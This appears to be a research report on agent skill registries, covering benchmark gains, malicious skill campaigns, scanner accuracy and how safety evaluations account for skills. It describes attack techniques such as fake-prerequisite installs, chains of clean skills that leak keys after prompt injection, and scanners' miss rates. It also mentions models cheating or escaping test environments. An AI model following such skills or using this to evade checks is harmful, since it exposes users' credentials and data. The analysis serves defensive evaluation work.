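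Tank and Nama (2026), in *The Regression Tax*, compared paired runs on longer office tasks, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and MiniMax-M2.7. Each model attempted 94 questions about financial documents and 392 spreadsheet tasks, once without skills and once with each of three small libraries. In total, 553 results changed from failure to success when skills were added, and 324 changed from success to failure. Sonnet gained 11 to 12 points on the spreadsheet tasks, which is too much to attribute to chance. Part of that gain may reflect tailoring, because the skills came from an analysis of each model's failures on the same benchmarks.

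Chance accounts for some of the 324 harmful flips, so they can't be read as a count of tasks that skills made harder. Even if skills do nothing, an agent with a 50% chance of passing a task will produce a harmful flip in a quarter of independent paired runs. Chance produces as many helpful flips on average, so it inflates both counts without biasing the net effect.

GPT-5.4-mini's spreadsheet results indicate how large that inflation can be. The model opened a skill on at most 1% of these tasks, yet 13% to 15% of its results flipped with each library, nearly as often for the worse as for the better. Tank and Nama attribute many flips of this kind to the skill descriptions in the prompt, but ordinary variation between runs could explain most of them. A second no-skill run would measure that variation.

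One of Tank and Nama's cases is harder to dismiss. Without skills, Sonnet correctly calculated a moving average of customs-duty rates as 37.708%. With each of the three libraries installed, it answered 38.757%, although it never opened a skill. Two of the skill descriptions contained the words "revised" and "customs", which may have led Sonnet to use a different set of figures. Tank and Nama recommend adding a run in which the agent can see the descriptions but can't open the skills.

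## What public registries contain

The search experiments described so far used fixed pools of skills that researchers had collected and filtered. A live registry changes daily and contains many duplicates and some malicious skills.

### How registries rank and label skills

ClawHub ranks search results mainly by relevance. According to OpenClaw's *HTTP API*, a skill's score combines how close its meaning is to the query, a bonus for exact matches with its name, and a small bonus for popularity. The popularity bonus has a cap, so a heavily downloaded skill can still rank below a better match. (This doesn't fit Chen and colleagues' finding that ClawHub's search needs exact word matches. They may have used a different version of it.)

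The skills.sh leaderboard ranks skills by usage. Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Benchmarking Utility and Security of Agent Skills*, note that the site doesn't guarantee the quality or security of every skill it lists. A popular skill may not be useful, since most of the leaderboard skills that Han and colleagues tested had no significant effect.

Some registries also add security labels to skills. ClawHub's scans can rate a skill as clean, suspicious or malicious. Programs that search ClawHub can use an optional filter to exclude suspicious skills. ClawHub's *Security Audits* describes the scan results as strong safety signals but not a guarantee. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) lists three scanners on ClawHub and three on skills.sh, but none on SkillsMP or skills.rest, a similar registry.

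People sometimes treat popularity as a sign of safety. ClawHub scanned one search-and-install skill and found that the skill marked others as "Trusted" if they had more than 1,000 downloads, without any security review.

### How research pools differ

Liu and colleagues' skill pool, which other search experiments reused, excludes duplicates and skills without permissive licences. On a live registry, copies of one skill can fill much of a short list and leave less room for alternatives.

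A frozen pool also goes out of date quickly. ClawHub grew more than twentyfold between February and November 2026. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tried to download skills from several registries and found that 21,800 listed skills were no longer in the repositories their listings pointed to. Another 121 skills pointed to seven abandoned repositories that a stranger could have taken over to change what those listings install.

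Registries also differ in the kinds of skills they hold. Holzbauer and colleagues found scripts in 44.1% of ClawHub's skills, compared with 12% to 16% of those from skills.sh, SkillsDirectory and GitHub. Liu and colleagues didn't collect their pool of skills through ClawHub, so it may not represent what an agent would find there.

The experiments scored agents on whether they found the right skill and completed the task, so if a pool contained a malicious skill, an agent could load it and still get full marks.

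### Agents that install skills

Vercel publishes find-skills, a skill that lets agents search for and install other skills. Under the instructions in the copy on Open Skill Index, the agent works out what the user needs, checks the skills.sh leaderboard for a well-known skill, and searches if the leaderboard has nothing suitable. If the user wants one of the results, the agent can install it.

The user's approval is a single "yes" in the conversation. The installation command in the instructions skips the installer's own confirmation prompts and makes the installed skill available in all the user's projects. ClawHub's scan of a copy of find-skills rated this a medium-severity concern. Mondoo, a security company, also flagged find-skills and lists 3 million installs for it. That figure doesn't measure how often agents use find-skills to install anything, or how often users refuse.

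In the benchmark experiments, nobody had to approve the agent's choice. With find-skills, the user can reject a bad choice, but only after the agent has decided which skills to suggest.

Users have little information about what a skill can do. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used models to read 6,309 listings from SkillsMP and ClawHub and infer each skill's capabilities. About 70% showed evidence of at least one powerful capability. Half could run shell commands, and 13% could access credentials such as passwords or API keys. These capabilities are often legitimate. A skill for testing software, for example, has to run commands. But few skill authors declare them. Of 6,061 listings with readable frontmatter, 770 named any tools the skill uses, and 59% of those understated what the skill could do. Even an accurate list offers no protection, because it pre-approves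 the named tools without blocking others.

### Measurements of vulnerable and malicious skills

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 42,447 skills from skills.rest and SkillsMP in December 2025 for *Agent Skills in the Wild*. They dropped duplicates, very short skills, non-English skills and skills whose repositories had disappeared, which left 31,132. Pattern rules and text classifiers picked out 12,847 candidates, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged whether each was vulnerable. It found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of the 31,132 skills.

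To check the method, two researchers labelled 200 skills by hand. By their labels, 86.7% of the skills the method flagged were vulnerable, and it flagged 82.5% of the vulnerable skills. Allowing for such errors, Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that the true share of vulnerable skills is between 23% and 30%.

Their broad definition of a vulnerability includes both deliberate password theft and careless habits, such as not specifying which version of a software library to use. They report that 5.2% of skills contain patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent". They assigned severity by type of pattern and didn't run the skills, so that figure isn't a count of malicious skills.

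A month later, an overlapping team tested skills by running them (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Do Not Mention This to the User*). They collected 98,380 skills from the same two registries and used pattern rules and GPT-5.2 to select 4,287 suspicious ones. They ran each in an isolated container with fake credentials and recorded its file access and network connections. They saw a warning sign, such as a connection to an undocumented website, in 762 cases. Two researchers then reviewed the code and logs and confirmed 157 skills as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. More than half of the malicious skills came from a single actor.

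This figure could be too low or too high. The researchers rechecked 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills they hadn't confirmed, and found that 1.9% were attacks the test had missed. If that share holds for all 4,130, the test missed about 80 attacks, and counting them would raise the rate to 0.24%. The researchers also never ran the 94,093 skills that had looked harmless at the first stage. But when Yang, Ying and colleagues reviewed the 157 skills, they confirmed only 95 as malicious, which would lower the rate to 0.10%. They judged 34 benign and 28 either risky without malicious intent or too ambiguous to classify.

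ClawHub briefly had a far higher rate of malicious skills. In late January 2026, attackers began uploading malicious skills disguised as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers. The security company Koi disclosed the campaign on 1 February and named it ClawHavoc. *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) reported that Koi first counted 341 malicious skills. By 5 February, Antiy CERT, the response team of another security company, had found 1,184 malicious packages in the registry's history, according to its report *ClawHavoc*. They came from 12 accounts, two of which had uploaded 1,067 of them.

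ClawHub still held 3,498 skills after a large clean-up, so malicious packages may have made up about a quarter of all uploads. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a lower estimate from Cisco of over 800 malicious skills, roughly 20% of the registry. One account's 60 malicious packages, downloaded 14,285 times in total, were still available when Antiy CERT published its report.

Many of these packages were probably near-identical. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86.3% used the same trick, telling the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite. When Yang, Ying and colleagues removed duplicates from that collection, 193 skills were left, and they confirmed 148 of those as malicious. The count of 1,184 is therefore a better measure of how much attackers uploaded than of how many different attacks they devised.

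Other counts fall between these extremes. The security company Snyk confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand, counting republished copies separately, according to its *Technical Report* (2026). Wang and colleagues report that the audit covered 3,984 skills, which makes the rate 1.9%. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 400 confirmed cases among 150,108 skills from seven registries, or 0.27%. Of the 400, 262 were previously undisclosed skills on three registries that already ran security checks. ClawHub added more screening after ClawHavoc, but Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills there that the screening hadn't blocked.

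### Why scanners flag so many skills

Registries' own scanners flag far more skills than researchers have confirmed as malicious. Holzbauer and colleagues report that scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23.0% on skills.sh and 6.0% on SkillsDirectory. Scanners also differ in which skills they flag. Of 27,111 skills from skills.sh that five scanners all checked, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner and only 33 by all five.

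Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that many of these were false alarms, because most scanners look at a skill without the software project it belongs to. A skill that reads passwords looks suspicious on its own but makes sense in a password manager's repository. They had a model check 2,887 of the skills flagged by both Cisco's scanner and a GPT-5.3-based one against their repositories. Only 15 (0.52%) remained suspicious.

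This is good evidence that many alarms are false, but 0.52% may be too low an estimate of how many are real. In the 15 cases, the skill fitted its repository and the repository itself looked suspicious, so the count might miss a malicious skill in an otherwise innocent repository. Two researchers checked 18 repositories by hand and judged them all benign, but that result could easily occur even if 10% of repositories were malicious. The comparison also left out ClawHub, whose skills have no GitHub repository to compare with, so it doesn't show how many of the alarms there were false.

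In November 2026, Yang, Ying and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills, most of which other researchers had written as test cases. Cisco's skill-scanner, used with the model Qwen3.6, had the best overall score among scanners that registries use. It missed 4.9% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 17.8% of benign ones. A community-made scanner called skill-vetter, used with the same model, missed 7.0% and wrongly flagged 6.3%. ClawHub's own rule-based scanner missed 92.6% of malicious skills and flagged no benign ones, though ClawHub also runs other scanners.

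Even a fairly accurate scanner will produce mostly false alarms if malicious skills are rare. Suppose a registry holds 100,000 skills and 160 are malicious, matching the 0.16% that Liu, Chen and colleagues found:

| | Cisco's skill-scanner | skill-vetter |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills it flags | 152 | 149 |
| Benign skills it flags | about 17,800 | about 6,300 |
| Share of flagged skills that are malicious | 0.8% | 2.3% |

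A scanner can therefore flag many skills on a registry even if few of them are malicious. False alarms may be even more common on a live registry than in tests. SkillSpector, a scanner from NVIDIA, advised against installing 45.8% of the ClawHub skills that Yang, Ying and colleagues looked up, but it wrongly flagged at most 22.2% of benign skills in their tests. One likely reason for the difference is that they left risky and ambiguous skills out of the tests, while a live registry contains many of both.

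The most common cause of false alarms was access to credentials or local settings. For example, one scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending its API key to the service that issued it, which is how such services normally identify their users.

### Clean skills that are unsafe together

Scanners usually check one skill at a time, but an agent may use several in one task and pass information between them. In *Scan Before You Install*, Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026) describe two harmless skills. One backs up the user's files, including secret keys, to a shared folder. The other helps with debugging by uploading recent files from that folder to a public website, on the assumption that they are only diagnostic logs. If a malicious web page persuades the agent to use the first and then the second, the keys become public. Neither skill contains malicious instructions, and testing either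 one alone wouldn't expose the problem.

Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, looked for insecure combinations among 13,598 skills that ClawHub had labelled clean. They recorded each skill's inputs, outputs and possible actions, then found 612 chains of skills in which private data could leave the computer or untrusted text could trigger a dangerous action. They tested these chains with three models in each of three agent frameworks, and on average 79.2% of the attacks worked. In 13.7% of the chains, a separate scanner had also rated every skill safe.

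Gandhi and colleagues found only two unsafe combinations among 1,587 skills from popular GitHub repositories. Part of the difference comes from the number of possible pairs. A collection of n skills has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or about 1.3 million for 1,587 skills and 92 million for 13,598. Li, Fu and colleagues therefore had over 70 times as many pairs to search, but they found about 300 times as many unsafe combinations. The two teams also used different detection methods and sources, so the remaining gap doesn't establish that ClawHub's skills are more dangerous together.

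A combination is dangerous only if the same agent has access to all the skills in it. Someone with 20 skills installed has 190 pairs to check, and adding one more skill creates 20 new pairs. A registry can't check these in advance without knowing which skills each user has installed, so the check has to happen on the user's side each time the agent adds a skill.

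## What each component implies about risk

A skill that makes an agent better at useful work may also make it better at harmful work. Misuse is harm the user wants, such as a break-in to a company's network, while an accident is harm the user doesn't want, such as an agent sending private files to a stranger because it followed a malicious skill.

How much registry access adds to either risk depends on where the agent's gain comes from. These invented scores, each out of 100 tasks, show five ways the runs can come out:

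| | No skill | Right skill handed over | Search | Search, right skills removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the search is weak | 30 | 60 | 35 | 32 |
| Large gain either way | 30 | 60 | 56 | 33 |
| Little gain, low baseline | 30 | 33 | 31 | 30 |
| Little gain, high baseline | 85 | 87 | 86 | 85 |
| Near-substitutes | 30 | 60 | 54 | 52 |

Without the run in the last column, an agent that finds the right skills is hard to distinguish from one that manages with near-substitutes.

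### When only the search is weak

Llama-3.3-70B gained 16.6 points on SRA-Bench when given the right skill and 0.7 points when it could choose freely from search results. A developer might conclude from the 0.7-point gain that registry access is harmless for this model.

Weak search gives little lasting protection against misuse. A user can find a skill on the registry's website and install it in the agent's folder before starting the agent, so the agent never has to search. A user can also connect the agent to a separate search system such as SkillSeek, which costs almost nothing to run. Changing the harness may be enough, since Llama did much better when Su and colleagues made it pick a skill from the same list. None of these changes requires a better model, and once one person has built a good search tool, everyone else can use it.

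How long a weakness lasts depends on the stage where it occurs. Better search can fix a discovery loss, and an instruction to load skills can fix part of a selection loss. An agent that can't carry out a procedure even when given the right instructions probably needs a better model or a better-written skill. This inability also lowers the handed-skill score, so a low score there is more reassuring than a low search score.

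Weak search gives some protection when the user doesn't know which skill the job needs. On a long, unattended task, the need for a skill may only become clear halfway through, when nobody is there to supply it. Weak search also reduces accidents because the agent seldom loads strangers' skills, including harmful ones. But this protection ends as soon as someone improves the search, and the developer may not notice the loss because the change looks like a simple upgrade.

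The most important safeguards here work regardless of who found the skill. One is restricting access to the model's most dangerous abilities. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company offers one underlying model in two versions: Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which organisations must apply to use. Another safeguard is monitoring what the agent does. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a system reviews the agent's reasoning and actions in most uses of GPT-6 Astra with tools, and can pause the conversation. The monitor runs alongside the agent, so the agent can still take a harmful action before the pause.

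### When the agent gains either way

Kimi K2.5 and the four models that used SkillRouter kept most of their gains when they had to search. A user of such an agent doesn't need to know that a skill exists in order to use it. The main limit on misuse is then what the registry contains, so screening uploads and removing harmful skills helps more than it would with an agent that searches badly.

The accident risk is also higher, because an agent that reliably finds and follows skills will probably follow a malicious one too, unless it can tell that the skill is malicious. Restricting the agent to a reviewed collection of skills would help, as would running it in a container with no access to passwords or private files.

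Tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, are only a partial guide to this risk. OpenAI sent 16,600 attack emails to its always-on agents, called dots, which run on GPT-6 Astra, and recorded no successful attacks. But an agent loads a skill in order to follow it, whereas it should never follow instructions in a stranger's email, so an agent that ignores every instruction in its inbox could still follow a harmful step in a skill it chose.

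### When skills add little

A small gain can mean that the agent doesn't need skills or that it can't use them. The risks are very different.

If an agent already succeeds without skills, the danger comes from the model's own ability, which the no-skill score measures. GPT-5.5 already succeeded without skills on Terminal-Bench. For such a model, cleaning up registries would do little to prevent misuse, and the developer has to rely on monitoring, access limits and the model's own refusals.

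If the agent fails with or without the right skill, it currently adds little to a user's ability to do that kind of harm. This is the most reassuring of the five results, but it applies only to the skill the experimenter supplied. A clearer skill might work, and the next model might succeed with the same one.

*When Skills Don't Help* (2026) argues that skills add very little in offensive cybersecurity. It reanalyses 180 runs of an agent on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a contestant breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The agent had between 591 and 36,001 tokens of documentation, and the longer versions brought almost no benefit. The paper attributes this to the agent's tools, which quickly returned strict, well-structured results, so the agent could correct its mistakes without instructions.

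This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. If the runs were split evenly, each of the four versions had 45 runs. At a pass rate near 50%, a difference of up to about 20 points between two versions could be due to chance, and the average gain in SkillsBench is smaller than that. The original experimenters also wrote the material as documentation, and the paper matched it to types of skill afterwards. So the result shows that giving an agent a skill needn't increase cyber risk, but it can't rule out an increase of ordinary size.

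Registry access exposes the agent to other people's instructions, so when skills add little, the developer can guard against accidents by simply switching it off.

### When near-substitutes do the work

An agent may do well in the search run even though the search keeps missing the right skill. This may be common, given how often Zhu and colleagues found equivalent tools.

Deleting one dangerous skill may do very little to prevent misuse. In the invented example, removing every right skill lowers the score only from 54 to 52. To prevent the harm, a registry's operators would have to find all the skills that serve the same purpose, many of which probably have legitimate uses. Limits on what the agent may do, such as which systems it can reach, apply regardless of which skill it loaded.

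Substitutes can also cause accidents, because a skill written for a slightly different job may include assumptions that are wrong for this one. Claude Haiku 4.5 did no harm when it copied the folder name from a skill's template, but the same kind of mistake with a skill for deleting old backups could delete backups the user still needs. A user can reduce this risk by requiring the agent to ask before doing anything it can't undo.

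### Which score to use

Users can easily supply a skill themselves, which is a reason to judge misuse risk by the handed-skill score. The main objection is that this score overstates the likely harm when no suitable skill is public. The skills in SkillsBench are better than most public ones, and some fit their test tasks suspiciously well. A harmful task may have no comparable skill on any registry. In that case, the handed-skill run measures what an agent can do when an expert has written down the whole procedure, and few people planning harm have such an expert.

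An expert who wants to cause harm might not need the agent. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research should measure harmful capability uplift, the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. By that standard, an agent that is handed the right skill should be compared with a person who has the same instructions and ordinary software. Suppose the agent succeeds at 30 of 100 harmful tasks alone and 60 with the right skill, but a person following the skill's text would succeed at 50. The agent then adds 10 tasks to what the person could do, although being handed the skill raises the agent's own total by 30.

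The search score depends on one search system and on what one registry held on one day, and it leaves out skills that people share privately. A low score may be out of date within weeks.

Reporting both scores avoids a choice between these errors. The search score estimates what an ordinary user gets now, and the handed-skill score estimates what a determined user could get, or what anyone could get once a suitable skill is public. Neither score is a strict limit, as OpenSkill's results on software tasks showed.

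How much a developer should rely on each score depends on whether it can still restrict the model after release. A company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back if someone uploads a dangerous skill the following month, so it should rely mainly on the handed-skill score. A company that runs the model on its own servers can tighten its safeguards later, so it could reasonably rely more on the search score, provided that it keeps testing.

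### When to test again

A gain that depends on skill quality can change after testing without any change to the model. In the earlier four-cell example, the agent solved 36 tasks when it had to search a registry of only general-purpose skills, and 40 when it was given the best of them. If someone then publishes the right skill for each task, those scores rise to 42 and 60, and a safety report written beforehand would understate both.

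Of the skills that Liu, Wang and colleagues set out to study in December 2025, 17.3% had disappeared before the team could analyse them. They suspect that many of the deleted skills were malicious. If so, testing a registry after a clean-up would understate the danger users had faced.

Developers already tend to retest when they have a new model. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic must discuss how a "significantly more capable" model affects its previous risk report. Registries call for further triggers:

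- **A better skill appears.** The developer keeps a fixed set of tasks that the agent fails, and hands it any promising new skill in that area. A clear gain calls for a full retest.
- **The search changes.** A registry may adopt a new ranking method, or the harness may start inserting results that the agent previously had to request.
- **An installed skill changes.** The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) advises users to stick to a version they have reviewed and to repeat the review after every update.
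- **The model or harness changes.** All the runs need repeating, including the handed-skill run, because an old skill may no longer suit the model.
- **The agent's permissions change.** A skill that was harmless when the agent could only read files may not be harmless once it can send email.

Skills written for an older model can make a newer one perform worse. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes launch advice that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable, and that users should consider removing them if it does better without them. A developer who reuses last year's test, in which the agent is handed its skills, could therefore underestimate what the new model can do.

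Nobody can run an agent on every uploaded skill. *SkillCT* (2026) can help monitor a registry because it estimates a new skill's quality without running it, using a reference set of 4,098 skills that SkillCT's makers have already assessed. But a well-written skill may not help a given agent with a given dangerous task, so evaluators should test a skill with a high estimate before drawing conclusions about its risk.

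A retest requires a saved copy of the old registry. Liu, Chen and colleagues published their collection software but no complete copy of the skills they collected, and they note that anyone who runs the software now will get a comparable set, not the same one. If the new score differs, the cause could be the agent or the registry. Running the new agent on the saved copy as well would separate the two effects.

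Even excellent triggers will miss some changes, such as a skill that spreads privately, so it makes sense to retest at fixed intervals too. In *Dynamic Agent Skills*, a survey of 124 papers, Li (2026) observes that skill benchmarks often report only final performance and leave out how the library changed.

### Loading skills without need

Selecting a skill carries its own risk, even when the agent succeeds at the task, because loading a skill it doesn't need exposes the agent to that skill's risks without any benefit.

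Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks and loads a skill on 600 of them, but needs one on only 200. In the collection that *MalSkills* examined, 0.27% of skills were confirmed as malicious. If the 400 unneeded skills were drawn at random from that collection, about one would be malicious. Real searches don't draw at random, so the true number could be higher or lower. An agent that loaded skills only when it needed them would avoid the risk from unneeded skills and lose nothing. The models in SRA-Bench loaded skills about as often on problems they could solve alone as on those they couldn't, so this unnecessary exposure may be large.

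Most of the risk comes from skills whose developers meant no harm. *SkillPrivus* (2026) reports 11 privacy violations in an ordinary marketplace skill that lets users "talk to" their Apple Health data. The paper's categories of harm include using data beyond the skill's stated purpose and combining data to learn more than any one piece reveals. Plugins, which add code to an agent, can similarly expand what it can access. According to *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), OpenClaw's native plugins run inside its central process with no sandbox, so a plugin for tidying files may also be able to read stored memory and past sessions.

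A clean security scan doesn't show that a skill is acceptable everywhere it might run. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) examined 29,257 skills that three scanners and a model acting as judge had all rated clean. In 705 of them, the instructions include an action that many organisations forbid an unattended agent to take, usually downloading code and running it. One company's installer line accounts for 506 of the 705. The other 199 make up 0.7% of the clean skills, and many may be legitimate, but whether the action is acceptable depends on where the agent is running, which can't be determined from the registry.

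Selection also depends on text that the skill's author controls. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) showed in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* that a skill's wording can affect which skill a search finds and which one an agent chooses. Even an honest author can create risk by writing too broad a description, which can lead an agent to load the skill, along with any permissions it grants, for tasks that nobody considered when reviewing it.

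One safeguard is to limit what a loaded skill can do. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal rule that a skill may activate only if the current task permits every tool the skill declares. ChatGPT's plugins, which OpenAI offered in 2023 and 2024, had a similar safeguard. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li et al., 2026), each plugin came with a list of the actions it could take, which reviewers checked before publication. Few skill authors declare their tools accurately, so the harness has to enforce the limit on the agent's actions rather than rely on the declaration.

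The other safeguard is to make models load skills less often. Claude Code has a setting that lets only the user invoke a given skill. Training can also teach a model when to skip a skill, but developers have a reason to train models to load more, because a good skill can't raise a model's score if the model never opens it. Training that simply makes a model load more skills will increase its exposure to risk as well as its score. Developers who train models to load more should report how often they load skills on tasks they can already do.

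### What developers and evaluators report

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* has one of the most detailed recent accounts of dangerous-capability testing. Its capability section mentions no skills from public registries. The testers chose the tools and gave them to the model, and how much else it could reach varied from test to test:

| Test | What the model had |
|---|---|
| ExploitGym (turning known software flaws into working attacks) | Source code and build materials; no internet, and no installing packages during a run |
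| Tests by the security company Irregular | Isolated environments without public internet |
| Attacks on a real browser and operating system | Codex, web access, up to 64 subagents and standard security tools |
| Predicting which virus shells for gene therapy will assemble | Python, web search and labelled data |

ExploitGym is close to a no-skill run. The browser and operating-system test wasn't a handed-skill run, because the supervising experts weren't allowed to give the model any knowledge or ideas. With web access, the agent could have found a public skill, but OpenAI doesn't report whether it looked for one.

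This omission matters little for OpenAI's cybersecurity rating, because Astra reached Critical, the level that calls for the company's strongest safeguards, without any skills from a registry. It matters more where a model falls just short of a threshold. On the gene-therapy test, Astra scored 0.528, and OpenAI's provisional threshold is 0.600. A good skill for that prediction task might close some of the gap or none of it, and finding out would require a run in which the model is given the skill directly.

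OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound on what the model can do, because other scaffolding (another word for the harness) could bring out more. It also attaches a condition when it describes the Critical rating in its *Safety overview*, where it says Astra has these abilities "with the right tools and access". Neither statement includes an estimate of how much a public skill might add.

Other developers vary in how much they report about tools. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the company tested the model with access to its internal tools. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared developers' methods in July 2025. One developer had named the tools it used in several cyber and self-improvement tests, but the entries for others read "none mentioned" or "no tests reported". The forum post *AI companies’ eval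 reports mostly don’t support their claims* criticizes companies for sometimes withholding crucial tools and so underestimating their models.

The help a model gets can greatly change its results. Another forum post, *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, cites an experimental scaffold in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that produced a 427-fold speedup. Skills are text and usually have smaller effects, but outsiders can make and share them much more easily than new scaffolds.

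Safety frameworks, which are developers' policies for handling dangerous capabilities, cover this under broader headings. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades them partly on how they account for post-training enhancements, which are improvements to a finished model such as better tools or prompts. It gives one framework, apparently Google DeepMind's, 25% on this criterion and recommends more detail about which enhancements the tests included. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) has sections on monitoring models after release and on updating model reports, where registry triggers would fit naturally.

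*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that results vary with tools, scaffolds and user expertise, and recommends that evaluators disclose their tests' limitations. For skills, evaluators could state in one sentence whether the agent had any, who supplied them and whether it could search for more.

Connecting a dangerous-capability test to a live registry can make it easier for the model to cheat or escape from the test environment, which is partly why OpenAI ran ExploitGym offline. Evaluators can still test search offline by copying the registry into the isolated environment and letting the agent search the copy.

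### A reporting template

Here is a completed report for the imaginary agent from the earlier examples, which attempted 100 tasks once in each run. The ranges are 95% intervals that account for how many tasks changed in each direction between runs.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and harness | Exact versions and reasoning setting, the same in every run |
| Registry snapshot | 1 December 2026; 60,000 skills after removing duplicates; copy saved offline |
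| Search | Agent writes its own queries and sees five results |
| Right skills | Written by people who hadn't seen the test tasks |
| No-skill run | 30 solved |
| Placebo run (irrelevant skill of equal length) | 26 solved |
| Handed-skill run | 60 solved; gain of 30 (19 to 41) |
| Right skill placed in every short list | 50 solved |
| Search run | 42 solved; gain of 12 (2 to 22) |
| Search run with the right skills removed | 36 solved |
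| Tasks where the search returned the right skill | 50 |
| Discovery loss | 13 (5 to 21) |
| Use loss | 5 (−1 to 11) |
| Loaded a skill on tasks it could solve alone | 18 of 30 |
| Permissions | Could read and write project files; no passwords, email or outside websites |
| Retest | On any of the five triggers, and by 1 March 2027 |

For misuse, the developer should plan around the roughly 50 tasks the agent would solve with a perfect search engine and the 60 it could solve if a user supplied the skills, rather than the 42 it solved in the search run.

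The line on unneeded loading is the most useful for assessing the risk of accidents. The agent loaded a skill on 18 of the 30 tasks it could do without one, each time following a stranger's instructions for a job it could probably have done alone. The agent's permissions kept the possible damage small during the test. A customer who gives the same agent access to email would need a new report, even if the model, harness and registry were unchanged.
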